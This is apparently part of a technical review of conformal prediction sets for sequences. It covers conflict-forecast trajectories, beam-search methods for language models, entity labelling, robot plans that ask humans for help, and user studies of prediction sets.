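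Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* why forecasting a single number of deaths is not enough. One forecast might give a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, while another gives a 40% chance of none and a 60% chance of one. Both averages are small (1.2 and 0.6 deaths), but only the first forecast includes a chance of disaster. They add that warnings are most useful where there has been little violence before, and that single-number forecasts for such places tend to stay near zero. Many of the countries that Basarkar and colleagues exclude had little previous violence.

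The challenge invited research teams to predict probability distributions of monthly deaths for July 2024 to June 2025, which includes the months of the i-block back-test. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts. Randahl and Vegelius entered a model that uses the four conflict states, with transition probabilities that depend on the current state and on political, economic and other data. The model simulates many future state paths and then draws a number of deaths for each violent month.

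In a preliminary evaluation on the years 2018 to 2023, this model came second on the main score, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the outcome. It scored 45.9, where lower is better, and a benchmark that reuses each country's last twelve months scored 49.4. The model came first on another score, which rewards giving high probability to what happens. A Markov model with these states can therefore be competitive when it has more information than the state history.

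Teams in the challenge submitted a separate distribution for each month, so it does not test forecasts of sequences. A model could score well even if it was wrong about how the months depend on each other. Timing is also a known weakness of such models. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which predicts distributions of deaths for small areas, finds that its models predict where deaths will occur better than when. Simulated state paths such as those of Randahl and Vegelius would allow a direct test of sequence forecasts, since a forecaster could rank whole trajectories by how often they occur in the simulations and check the coverage of the resulting sets.

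PRIO has since rebuilt the software that produces the VIEWS forecasts. One benefit, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), is that models that focus on uncertainty are easier to develop.

Basarkar and colleagues leave additional data to future work and expect both of their methods to extend naturally to transition probabilities that depend on it. The extension is straightforward for the highest-probability set but harder for the i-block method, because transition probabilities that change with economic or political conditions break its exact guarantee. Including these conditions in the state could restore the guarantee, but would leave fewer blocks to compare.

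## Experiments on sequences predicted by learned models

The conflict chain has only 64 six-month trajectories, few enough to list, but a neural network that generates its output piece by piece can produce far more sequences than any computer could list. Researchers have still built prediction sets for the output of such models, using the model's own probabilities as scores.

In most of these studies, the model has to recover one correct output rather than predict an unknown future. The sum 1789 + 111 has only one answer, so all the uncertainty comes from the model, and a perfect model would need only one sequence in its set at any coverage target. In a conflict forecast, even a forecaster who knows the transition matrix faces many possible trajectories. Coverage depends on exchangeable cases in both settings, but the law that sets grow exponentially with the horizon applies only to unknown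 futures. Small sets for sums or molecules are therefore weak evidence of how small a set of conflict trajectories could be. People can also use a long list of answers differently from a long list of forecasts, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023) point out in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, whereas nobody can check a forecast before the events happen.

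### Filtering a fixed beam

Deutschmann and colleagues use autoregressive models, which produce text in small units called tokens. The models give each possible next token a probability that depends on the input and the tokens so far. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One model adds two whole numbers, with answers of at most 5 tokens. The other predicts the product of a chemical reaction, written as a string of at most 50 tokens.

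Beam search is the usual way to find probable outputs. At each step, it extends every partial sequence by every possible token and keeps only the b most probable results. It can discard the correct sequence if an early token is improbable, even if later tokens would make the full sequence probable.

Their first method runs an ordinary beam search and then filters the results. To set the filter, it uses only the calibration records whose correct sequence is in the beam, and it chooses a score threshold that keeps the correct sequence in at least 1 − α of such cases. Overall coverage is then

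P(correct sequence in beam) × P(filter keeps it, given that it is in the beam).

The forecaster chooses the second factor but can only estimate the first, so the guarantee uses a lower confidence limit for it.

The addition model's beam of five sequences contained the correct answer 96.1% of the time. At 1 − α = 95%, the filtered sets contained it 91.3% of the time, just above the guaranteed 91.1%. The reaction model's beam of five contained the correct product only 64.1% of the time, and the filtered sets contained it 60.8% of the time. Raising 1 − α to 99% increased the filtered sets' coverage to 63.4%, and no choice of α can bring it above 64.1%. Doubling the beam to ten sequences raised this limit only to 69.9%.

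### Calibrating the beam width at every step

The second method removes this ceiling by letting the beam width vary. It scores the first token of every correct answer in the calibration data and sets a threshold that removes the lowest-scoring fraction α. It then scores the first two tokens of the remaining answers, removes a fraction α of those, and continues in this way. For a new input, the search keeps every partial sequence that meets the threshold for its step.

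If the earlier thresholds have kept the correct answer to the new input, it is exchangeable with the calibration answers they also kept, so the next threshold removes it with probability at most α. Coverage after L steps is therefore at least (1 − α)^L. For example, with 999 calibration records, five steps and 98% coverage per step, the thresholds remove 20, 19, 19, 18 and 18 records, or 94 in total. The new answer is equally likely to hold any of 1,000 places, so it remains after all five steps with probability 0.906, slightly above the bound of 0.98⁵ = 0.904.

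| Task | Per step | Guarantee | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 99% | 0.951 | 0.961 | 10.4 |
| Additions | 98% | 0.904 | 0.924 | 4.8 |
| Additions | 95% | 0.774 | 0.823 | 1.8 |
| Reactions | 99.5% | 0.778 | 0.806 | 47 |
| Reactions | 99% | 0.605 | 0.693 | 4.1 |

Coverage was higher than the guarantee because many answers end before the last step. The search stops when all its sequences have ended, so it applies fewer thresholds to short answers. Coverage also varied considerably with the length of the sum, and Deutschmann and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for groups of similar length.

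At 99.5% coverage per step, the reaction model's prediction sets contained the correct product 80.6% of the time, well above what either fixed beam could reach. But the sets were on average 25 times as large as they would have been if sequences had been added from most to least probable only until the correct product appeared, and many contained more than 100 sequences. Guaranteeing 90% coverage over 50 steps would require about 99.8% coverage per step and probably much larger sets.

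At similar coverage, the two methods had mixed results. For reactions, the variable beam covered 69.3% with 4.1 sequences on average, while a filtered beam of ten covered 69.2% with up to ten. For additions, the variable beam needed 10.4 sequences on average to cover 96.1%, while a filtered beam of five covered 95.2% with at most five. Deutschmann and colleagues recommend the variable beam for accurate models, but the addition results suggest that a fixed beam can be better if its coverage ceiling is high enough.

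The filtered beam uses a single threshold for whole sequences, but it calibrates that threshold only on records whose correct sequence is in the beam. Calibrating it on all the records and then finding every sequence that meets it would guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α at any length. The prefix search described earlier can find these sequences without the exhaustive search that Deutschmann and colleagues consider intractable. With a threshold of 0.001, for example, it holds at most 1,000 partial sequences at any step. It would become slow only if the correct sequences often had tiny probabilities, as may be the case for reactions.

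### COVER: one target for the whole sequence

*COVER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the variable beam in two ways. First, it tunes all the thresholds together so that a fraction 1 − α of the calibration sequences passes every step, instead of fixing the same loss at each step. Second, it uses several thresholds per step, because a single threshold tends to remove sequences with rare tokens, which the model gives low probabilities even when they are correct. It groups tokens whose correct sequences have similar score distributions and gives each group its own threshold. Tokens with too little data share a threshold.

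With coverage of (1 − α)^L, the forecaster can still reach high coverage by choosing a smaller α for longer sequences. The practical gain from COVER would be smaller sets, because it can allow more misses at the steps where doing so removes the most candidates. But the paper reports no experiments, so the size of this gain is unknown.

COVER's guarantee is also weaker. It limits the failure rate to α plus error terms that shrink as the calibration data grow. These terms add up over all steps and groups, so the guaranteed coverage can fall as sequences get longer, although Chen and colleagues describe it as independent of length. Suppose there are 10,000 calibration sequences, the target is 90%, each step has one group and misses are spread evenly over the steps. With 90% confidence, the bound then guarantees about 87% coverage for 5 steps but only 69% for 50. The proof also treats the thresholds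 as fixed, although the method tunes them on the calibration data.

### Labels for whole sentences

Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text and classifying them as people, places, organisations or other things. The model gives each word a label. In "Sarah is from New York City", the correct labels mark "Sarah" as a person, "New" as the beginning of a place name, and "York" and "City" as its continuation. With nine labels available for each word, this six-word sentence has 531,441 possible labellings.

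In *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction*, Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik (2026) build sets of complete labellings of a sentence. Their model scores how well each label fits its word and how well it follows the previous label, so the labels form a Markov chain given the sentence. A beam search finds the 100 best labellings. If these are not enough to reach the threshold, the method returns the set of all labellings, which is certain to contain the correct one but is useless. In their experiments, 100 labellings were enough for coverage of up to about 99%.

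They tested several scores on Wikipedia sentences in nine languages, with a 95% target:

| Score | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the labelling | 96.8% | 1.84 |
| Total probability of all labellings down to this one | 99.5% | 45.5 |
| Rank of the labelling | 94.4% | 1.33 |
| Probability and rank, by intersecting two sets | 95.0% | 1.36 |

The second score, which adds up probabilities as a highest-probability set does, gave by far the largest sets. A few labellings often have most of the probability, so a set slightly short of its threshold may have to add dozens of very improbable labellings to reach it. The intersection avoids this by limiting how far down the ranking a set can go.

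Average coverage again concealed differences between cases. With one threshold for all sentences, coverage was too high for short sentences and too low for long ones. Singer and colleagues therefore calibrated separately for five ranges of length, still with a 95% target:

| Words in sentence | Coverage, one threshold | Size | Coverage, threshold by length | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 98.4% | 1.82 | 96.5% | 1.30 |
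| 11–20 | 97.8% | 1.84 | 96.7% | 1.57 |
| 21–30 | 96.6% | 1.84 | 96.6% | 1.82 |
| 31–40 | 95.2% | 1.84 | 96.2% | 2.27 |
| More than 40 | 93.3% | 1.84 | 95.8% | 6.09 |

Grouping makes the size of a set indicate how hard the sentence is. Under the single threshold, sets averaged about 1.8 labellings whatever the sentence's length, although long sentences were harder. Grouping by language had a similar effect. It raised coverage for Russian from 92.3% to 96.1% and the average set size from 1.9 to 6.7 labellings, while the average for Spanish fell from 1.8 to 1.2.

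Grouping sentences by the number of names they contain is harder, because the model has to predict that number. Singer and colleagues instead find the plausible types for each name and keep only labellings that give every name one of its plausible types. They require higher confidence for each name when the model's best labelling contains more names. For sentences with five names, coverage rose from 90.7% to 95.7%, but the average set grew from 2.1 to 28.6 labellings. Coverage was better distributed, but few users would find such a long list practical.

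The choice of model affected set size much more than coverage. On a set of news articles, four models covered between 94.2% and 94.8% of sentences at a 95% target. Their average set size ranged from 4.6 labellings, for a model trained on similar news text, to 25.2, for one trained on Wikipedia.

### Robot plans built one action at a time

A robot must choose one action before going on to the next, so it cannot use a list of complete plans the way a chemist can use a list of molecules. Allen Ren and colleagues proposed a method for this problem in 2023, and *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes and extends it. In this method, a large language model receives an instruction, a description of the surroundings and the actions taken so far, and assigns a confidence to each possible next action.

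The calibration data are missions with known correct plans. Each plan's nonconformity score is one minus the lowest confidence that the model gives to any correct action in the plan. If the confidences are 0.97, 0.62 and 0.91, the score is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The usual rank argument then gives a confidence threshold that the lowest confidence in a new mission's correct plan meets with probability 1 − α. As with the largest-error score for numerical forecasts, there is no need to divide α among the steps.

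The robot builds the set as it acts. At each step, it lists the actions whose confidence meets the threshold. If there is only one, the robot takes it. If there are several, it asks a person, who picks the correct one or stops the robot if none is correct. As long as the correct plan meets the threshold at every step, the correct action is always listed, so the robot stays on that plan and the model receives the same descriptions as it would in a calibration mission.

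Wang and colleagues measured how often the robot has to ask for help in simulated missions in a small grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. The robot used a language model with one billion parameters to choose among six possible actions. Before any training on these missions, it had to ask for help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 missions reduced this to 12.7% of steps at a 95% target. CoFineLLM, which adds a penalty during fine-tuning when the set contains both the correct action and another action, reduced it to 9.7%.

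| Target | Steps with help: ordinary | Steps with help: CoFineLLM | Missions without help: ordinary | Missions without help: CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

At the 95% target, CoFineLLM's robot asked for help at fewer than one step in ten, but because requests add up over a mission, it still needed help in half of all missions. CoFineLLM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning nearly disappeared at the 96% target.

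The robot produced a correct plan in 96% to 99% of missions at every target, even when the target was 85%, possibly because a mission can have several correct plans. For example, turning left twice has the same result as turning right twice, so an action that differs from the recorded plan may still succeed. If so, the thresholds were stricter than necessary and caused unnecessary requests for help.

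Wang and colleagues also tested 80 missions in a different grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and toy cars, using the old threshold. The robot asked at 6.0% of steps and succeeded in 98.1% of missions. This is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover new environments, and 80 missions in one of them cannot replace it.

### The future behaviour of a fixed policy

Before starting a robot or other automatic system, an operator may want to know how the whole run is likely to go. Chance events make this uncertain even if the system always follows the same rules. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories* (Dietterich and Hostetler, 2022) studies this problem for a fixed policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so if the policy also depends only on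 the current state, the states form a Markov chain.

In Dietterich and Hostetler's first example, a policy manages tamarisk, an invasive tree, in a river network with seven sections. Each section is empty, invaded or occupied by a native tree, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 states. Over 50 steps there are about 10¹⁶⁷ conceivable state sequences, so no list of them could be useful. Dietterich and Hostetler predict one number per step, the total reward so far, which here reflects the total cost of damage and treatment. Their method produces a band that should contain the entire cost curve with a stated probability.

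One method uses the starting state to estimate a lower and upper limit for each step. It then applies a conformal correction, widening these limits by an amount based on the largest scaled error at any step of each calibration run, as in the comparison of joint forecasts. In simulations with four coverage targets and four amounts of data, the widened bands met the target in all 16 settings, allowing for sampling error in the 5,000 test runs, while the uncorrected limits met it in none.

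The second example, battles in the video game StarCraft 2, was harder. The basic method met the target in only 6 of 16 settings. Its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so these misses do not contradict it. A more cautious version, which uses an upper confidence limit for the threshold, met the target in all 16.

Dietterich and Hostetler also checked whether the misses depended on the starting state. They found little sign of this for tamarisk. For StarCraft at a 90% target, misses were concentrated in battles where one side began with far more units. Of the 21 starting combinations that gave the blue team at least ten more units than the red team, 13 had miss rates significantly above 10%. With 20 blue units against 7 red ones, the band missed 38% of the time. An operator who always starts with a large advantage would therefore need a separate threshold for such battles.

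The StarCraft rewards were whole numbers at first, which produced many tied scores. Some bands therefore covered 98% of runs when the target was 90% or 95%. Adding a small random amount to each reward broke the ties and made the bands narrower.

### Trajectory coverage for language-model agents

Companies have begun to use language models as agents that make several decisions in succession. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies agents that first classify network traffic as normal or as some type of attack, then identify the particular attack. Each stage gives a prediction set. Trajectory coverage is the probability that every stage's set contains the correct label for that stage:

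P(y₁ ∈ C₁ and y₂ ∈ C₂ and … and y_K ∈ C_K).

This is joint coverage over decisions instead of time steps. It does not bound how often the agent has to ask a person for help, which depends on how many labels the sets contain.

By the Bonferroni argument, the trajectory's miss rate is at most the sum of the stages' error rates αₖ. If each αₖ instead limits the chance of a miss given that all earlier stages succeeded, coverage is at least the product of the terms 1 − αₖ. The variable beam of Deutschmann and colleagues falls under the second case because it calibrates each step on the answers that the previous steps kept.

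Li tested six language models on two collections of network traffic. Splitting a 10% error rate equally between the two stages gave an average trajectory coverage of 92.7%. Coverage exceeded 90% partly because cases that were hard at one stage tended to be hard at the other, so some misses coincided. Errors can also coincide simply because the first-stage label determines which labels the second stage may choose from. An error at the first stage then makes an error at the second almost certain.

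With more than two stages, trajectory coverage can't be calculated just from how often each pair of stages fails together. Suppose that each of three stages fails in 10% of runs and each pair fails together in 5%. If these joint failures are always failures of all three, each stage also fails alone in 5% of runs, and 20% of trajectories have at least one failure. If all three never fail together, only 15% do. Subtracting the three overlaps from the total of 30% gives 15%, which is too low in the first case. Li proposes an upper limit that subtracts only overlaps whose pairs link the stages in a tree, here two of the three. This gives 20%, which is not too low in either case. Li's experiments use only two stages, so coverage over longer chains of decisions is still untested.

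The guarantee failed when Li calibrated a classifier on one collection of traffic and used it on the other. The sets missed the correct label every time in all 12 tests, even though the model's best guess was right in up to 78% of cases. The model was less confident on the new traffic, so almost no label met the threshold set during calibration, and between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. A user could notice the empty sets without knowing the correct labels.

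### How an agent's own choices can break exchangeability

An agent can also cause such a mismatch itself. A conflict forecast normally has little effect on the conflict, but an agent's early decisions determine its later inputs. Suppose the second stage of a security agent receives the correct first-stage label during calibration, but receives the first stage's best guess when deployed. When that guess is wrong, the first stage's prediction set may still contain the correct label, so the trajectory is still covered at that point. But the second stage now has an input unlike any in its calibration data.

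For example, suppose the first stage's set contains the correct label in 95% of runs, but its best guess is correct in only 80%. In 15% of runs, then, the agent passes on a wrong label even though the set contains the correct one. If the second stage covers 95% of cases after a correct label but only 50% after a wrong one, trajectory coverage is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 83.5%, below the 90% that the separate guarantees seem to imply. The robot method avoids this because a person chooses the correct action from the set before the robot continues.

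When no person is involved at every step, the remedy is to calibrate on complete runs in which the agent acts on its own earlier outputs. These runs are exchangeable with new ones if the agent and its rules stay the same and the starting conditions come from the same population. Dietterich and Hostetler's guarantee relies on this exchangeability. It no longer applies if an operator sees a forecast of high costs and changes the policy, because the calibration runs followed the old policy.

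The threshold can cause the same problem. If it determines when an agent asks for help, lowering it changes what the agent does and therefore what it sees afterwards. Old runs no longer show how the agent behaves under the new threshold, so the designer has to choose the threshold first and measure coverage on new runs. Even complete runs can stop being exchangeable if one affects the next. For instance, when a security agent blocks an attack, the attacker may try something else, and the next day's traffic will differ from the calibration traffic.

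## Usefulness: decisions, summaries and studies with people

A prediction set can have exactly the stated coverage and still not help anyone decide what to do. Basarkar and colleagues argue that decision-makers need a reliable sense of the range of plausible outcomes. A list of trajectories provides this only if users can absorb it and know what they can conclude from it.

### What a user can conclude from a set

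For a country at peace in the four-state conflict chain, the smallest 80% set for the next six months has eleven trajectories with a total probability of 80.7%. One trajectory has no deaths, and six have deaths in only one month, a different month for each. In the other four, deaths begin in month two, three, four or five and continue every month through month six.

If a prediction set contains the real future, any property shared by every trajectory in the set also holds for the real future. None of the eleven trajectories has a second outbreak, a war that ends within the six months, or an outbreak in month one that lasts into month two. The probability that the real future has none of these features is at least 80%, because a future with any of them would be outside the set. If each feature were instead ruled out separately with a probability of 80%, the guaranteed probability that all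 three are absent would be only 40%.

A user can check whether every trajectory in the set has a property without reading the whole set. If the set consists of all trajectories above a probability threshold, the user only needs to find the most probable trajectory that lacks the property and compare its probability with the threshold. For example, the most probable trajectory in which a war begins and ends within six months is 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, with a probability of 0.010. The least probable member of the set has a probability of 0.018, so no member contains such a war. For many properties, a Viterbi search can do this check even when the set has hundreds of millions of members.

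*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which clinicians said they wanted to use prediction sets in a similar way, to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

### What a user cannot conclude

Readers can infer little about a trajectory's probability from its presence in a set, which is also why composition charts are misleading. In the set of eleven, six months of peace is 29 times as probable as the least probable member. Someone who treats all members as equally likely would give continued peace a 9% chance, but its true probability is 51%.

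Coverage can also fall below the target among the sets that a user chooses to act on. Suppose a user receives many 80% sets and acts only when no member contains war, which happens in a quarter of the forecasts. The sets miss the truth in at most 20% of all forecasts, but all of these misses could be in the quarter that the user acts on, so up to 80% of the user's "no war" conclusions could be wrong. If a user draws a conclusion in a fraction f of forecasts, the guarantee limits the conclusion's error rate only to α/f. For example, a user who acted on the one-month i-block sets only after a month of de-escalation would be wrong about two times in three.

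Choosing between several sets for the same forecast has a similar effect. If a forecaster calculates 80% sets by two methods and issues whichever is smaller, the miss rate can be as high as 40%. One remedy is to choose the method, the target and the cases of interest in advance and calibrate only on past cases that fit the same description.

Users also cannot keep a set up to date by deleting trajectories that have become impossible. If the first month is peaceful, ten of the eleven trajectories remain, and the probability that one of them is correct is 87%. If violence breaks out in the first month, only one remains, and the probability that it is correct is 23%. The original 80% is an average over both cases, so the forecaster has to issue a new set each month.

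### Worst cases and expected costs

Suppose an aid agency has staff in a country at peace and must decide whether to keep them there for the next three months. The costs, invented for this example, are in thousands of dollars:

| Action | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Keep staff in the country | 0 | 100 |
| Move staff out | 20 | 20 |

The 80% set contains two trajectories, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Neither includes war, so keeping the staff in place costs nothing. An agency that chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost therefore keeps them there. The 85% set adds (1, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 3). The second of these ends in war and has a probability of only 4.7%, but it raises the worst-case cost of staying to 100, so the agency moves its staff out.

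An agency that wants to minimize expected cost needs to know the probability of war, which is 10%. Staying costs 10 on average and moving costs 20, so this agency keeps its staff in place whatever the coverage target is.

The worst-case rule can be the less cautious of the two. If war cost 300 instead of 100, staying would have an expected cost of 30, and the second agency would move its staff. The first agency would still keep its staff in place if it used the 80% set, because that set doesn't include war and the agency therefore leaves the cost of war out of its calculation.

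### The decision theory of prediction sets

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, identify the kind of decision-maker for whom prediction sets are the right form of forecast. This person wants an upper limit on cost that holds with probability at least 1 − α and is as low as possible on average. In finance, such a limit is called value at risk. It does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are, just as the aid agency's calculation leaves out war.

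Their first result concerns a user who knows only the set and its coverage. If α is below one half, no rule for choosing actions has a better guarantee than the worst-case rule, because coverage alone does not exclude a process in which the outcome is always the member of the set that is worst for the chosen action.

The second result is that even someone who knows the full probability distribution can decide just as well from a prediction set, as long as the set suits the decision. One such set contains every outcome for which the best action keeps the loss within that action's limit. The loss stays within this limit with probability at least 1 − α, so the set has the required coverage. Applying the worst-case rule to the set then gives a limit at least as good.

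For the aid agency at 85%, this set consists of the five trajectories without war, which have a total probability of 90%. Under the worst-case rule, the agency then keeps its staff in place at no cost. The ordinary 85% set has only four trajectories, but one of them contains war, so the same rule leads to a cost of 20, even though both sets give the 85% guarantee. The smallest set is therefore not always the most useful.

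Users with different costs need different prediction sets. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one forecast can serve many risk-averse users. Calibrated probabilities can serve many users who minimise expected cost. Probabilities are calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same forecast, each outcome occurs as often as the forecast implies. A user with no other information then minimises expected cost by acting as if the forecast were correct.

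But calibrating a whole distribution can be difficult. Hullman and colleagues note that the data required grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. The aid agency needs only the probability of war, which is much easier to calibrate than the probability of every trajectory.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their approach on chest X-rays of four types: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. A table gave the benefit of each action for each condition on a scale from 0 to 10. Doing nothing scored 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while ordering more tests scored 4 and 8 respectively. If a prediction set contains both conditions, the worst-case rule leads to more tests.

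Choosing the action with the highest expected benefit gave the highest average benefit, but it left more than 60% of COVID-19 patients without any action. Kiyani and colleagues' method, with α set to 2%, reduced that share to below 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%. It also gave higher guaranteed benefits than ordinary conformal sets at every error rate they tested.

The guarantee holds on average over all decisions, so it does not limit how often the agency is wrong when it keeps its staff in place. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each action to future work.

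### Making a large set readable

The eleven six-month trajectories from peace fall into three simple groups, so a short description can replace the list without losing anything. Most large sets are less regular, so a short summary has to include extra trajectories or leave out detail. The table compares several summaries of this forecast, all of which reach 80% coverage under the true transition matrix.

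| Summary | Lines to read | Trajectories included | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 11 | 11 | 80.7% |
| Five shared beginnings | 5 | 12 | 81.3% |
| One shared beginning | 1 | 16 | 80.1% |
| Central sequence with up to two differences | 1 | 22 | 81.7% |
| Two-month periods | 4 | 40 | 83.2% |

A shared beginning, or prefix, stands for every trajectory that starts with it. The single prefix in the table is two months of peace. It leaves out three of the eleven trajectories in the smallest set and adds eight others. It rules out deaths in the first two months but does not restrict months three to six, so the user can no longer rule out a second outbreak or a war that ends within the six months.

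In *Conformal Structured Prediction*, Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024) give a general way to make this trade-off. They arrange outcomes in a graph, such as a tree, in which each node stands for all the outcomes below it. The forecaster sets the maximum number of nodes a user should have to read, and the method looks for a selection within that limit that reaches the required probability and includes as few outcomes as possible. If the nodes are prefixes, the selection includes 16 trajectories with one, two or three prefixes, 14 with four, 12 with five and 11 with seven.

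*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) uses a similar method for labels in a known hierarchy and keeps the standard coverage guarantee. The hierarchy could group trajectories by when violence begins or how long it lasts, instead of by prefix.

Another option is to use coarser states. Recording only whether each two-month period has any deaths shortens the list to four sequences for 80% coverage. One has no deaths, and in the others deaths begin in the first, second or third period and recur in every later one. But these four sequences correspond to 40 of the 64 possible trajectories. Merging the four conflict states into "deaths" and "no deaths" alone doesn't shorten the list, because each sequence of merged states corresponds to exactly one trajectory once the current state is known.

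The forecaster can also build the detailed set first and then convert its sequences to two-month periods. This never lowers coverage, but here it gives six sequences instead of four. Building the set directly from a coarser record can invalidate the i-block guarantee, because the coarser record is generally not a Markov chain.

The simplest summary is a central sequence with an allowed number of differences. Here the centre is six months without deaths and up to two months may differ, so the user has to remember only "at most two months with deaths". This summary includes twice as many trajectories as necessary, but leaves out every trajectory with three or more months of deaths. The omitted trajectories have a total probability of 18% and would probably be the most harmful.

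Hullman and colleagues suggest letting experts query a set for the outcomes that matter to them. For long horizons, this may be more practical than any summary, because the threshold check described earlier is enough to resolve many such queries without listing the sequences in the set.

### Experiments with people

Several large experiments have tested whether prediction sets help people choose the right label for a picture or text. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to identify an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of a name in a sentence. They also randomly assigned each person to receive no help, a model's three best guesses, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as the three guesses.

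People with conformal sets were statistically significantly more accurate than people with three guesses in all three tasks. The sets were shorter, with 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, and their size varied with the model's uncertainty, so the design can't fully separate the effects of these two advantages. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. In the emotion and name tasks, the model's best guess was right more often than people were with any kind of help.

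A follow-up test of the emotion task used a less efficient method that raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned a statistical test of this difference, but it fits the pattern that people do better with smaller sets.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found less benefit. The study recruited 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no predictions, the model's best guess, its ten best guesses, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Twelve of the images had distortions such as blur or snow, which made the model less reliable.

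On easy distorted images, accuracy was 79.5% with conformal sets, 85.7% with ten guesses and 89.6% with one. On hard distorted images, the results depended on set size:

| Average set size | No predictions | Best guess | Ten guesses | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets of 30 labels helped considerably. People did much better with the sets of 91 labels than with the model's guesses, but no better than when they were shown nothing. People also overlooked correct labels in the sets. On ordinary images, when people shown conformal sets chose a wrong label, the set contained the right one 60% of the time.

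These findings conflict less than they appear to. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 possible labels and very small sets, and showed no confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues used far more labels and showed confidence scores with the model's guesses but not with the conformal sets, so their comparison partly measures the value of the scores.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people are more accurate when they must choose from the prediction set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. Some could choose only from the set, while others could also select "Other" and give a different label. The restricted group was more accurate across the range of error rates at which the system worked well. People without help were right 76.0% of the time, and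 the model was right 84.8% of the time.

Requiring people to choose from a prediction set harms those who would have been right on their own but whose answer is missing from the set. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) find a trade-off between avoiding this harm and improving average accuracy. Their method for limiting how often the harm happens depends on an assumption about people's choices that nobody can verify.

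Equal coverage doesn't ensure equal benefit either. In randomised trials with three tasks, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues found that prediction sets improved accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, 2024). Calibrating each group separately widened the gap because it made the sets larger for the groups that were already hard. The researchers recommend equalising set sizes instead. For conflict forecasts, that would lower coverage where the future is least certain, so equal coverage is still better for users who rely on conclusions such as "no war".

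### From labels to trajectories

None of these experiments gave people sets of whole trajectories. The closest is the experiment in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, an AI agent scored the possible actions, and the player could choose only from those that scored close to the best. Players with this help scored about 30% higher than players without it and more than 2% higher than the agent alone.

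This shows that a short list can improve a series of connected decisions. But the lists contained actions instead of possible futures and had no coverage guarantee. The researchers adjusted the list length to maximise the score, so the result doesn't show that a list with 80% or 95% coverage would help.

The label experiments suggest that large trajectory sets would be hard to use. Even the smallest 80% sets for six months of the conflict chain have 11 to 22 members, and each member takes longer to read than a single label. Small trajectory sets may also lack the benefits found in the label experiments. Someone who looks at a photo can often recognise the right label in a list, but a planner cannot check which future is correct. The planner also has to choose an action that suits several futures, which none of the labelling tasks required.

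A direct test of usefulness would give planners the same histories and cost tables, and compare the decisions they make when shown a full prediction set, a short summary or the probabilities of a few important events. The average cost of their decisions would matter more than whether they could identify the trajectory that occurred.
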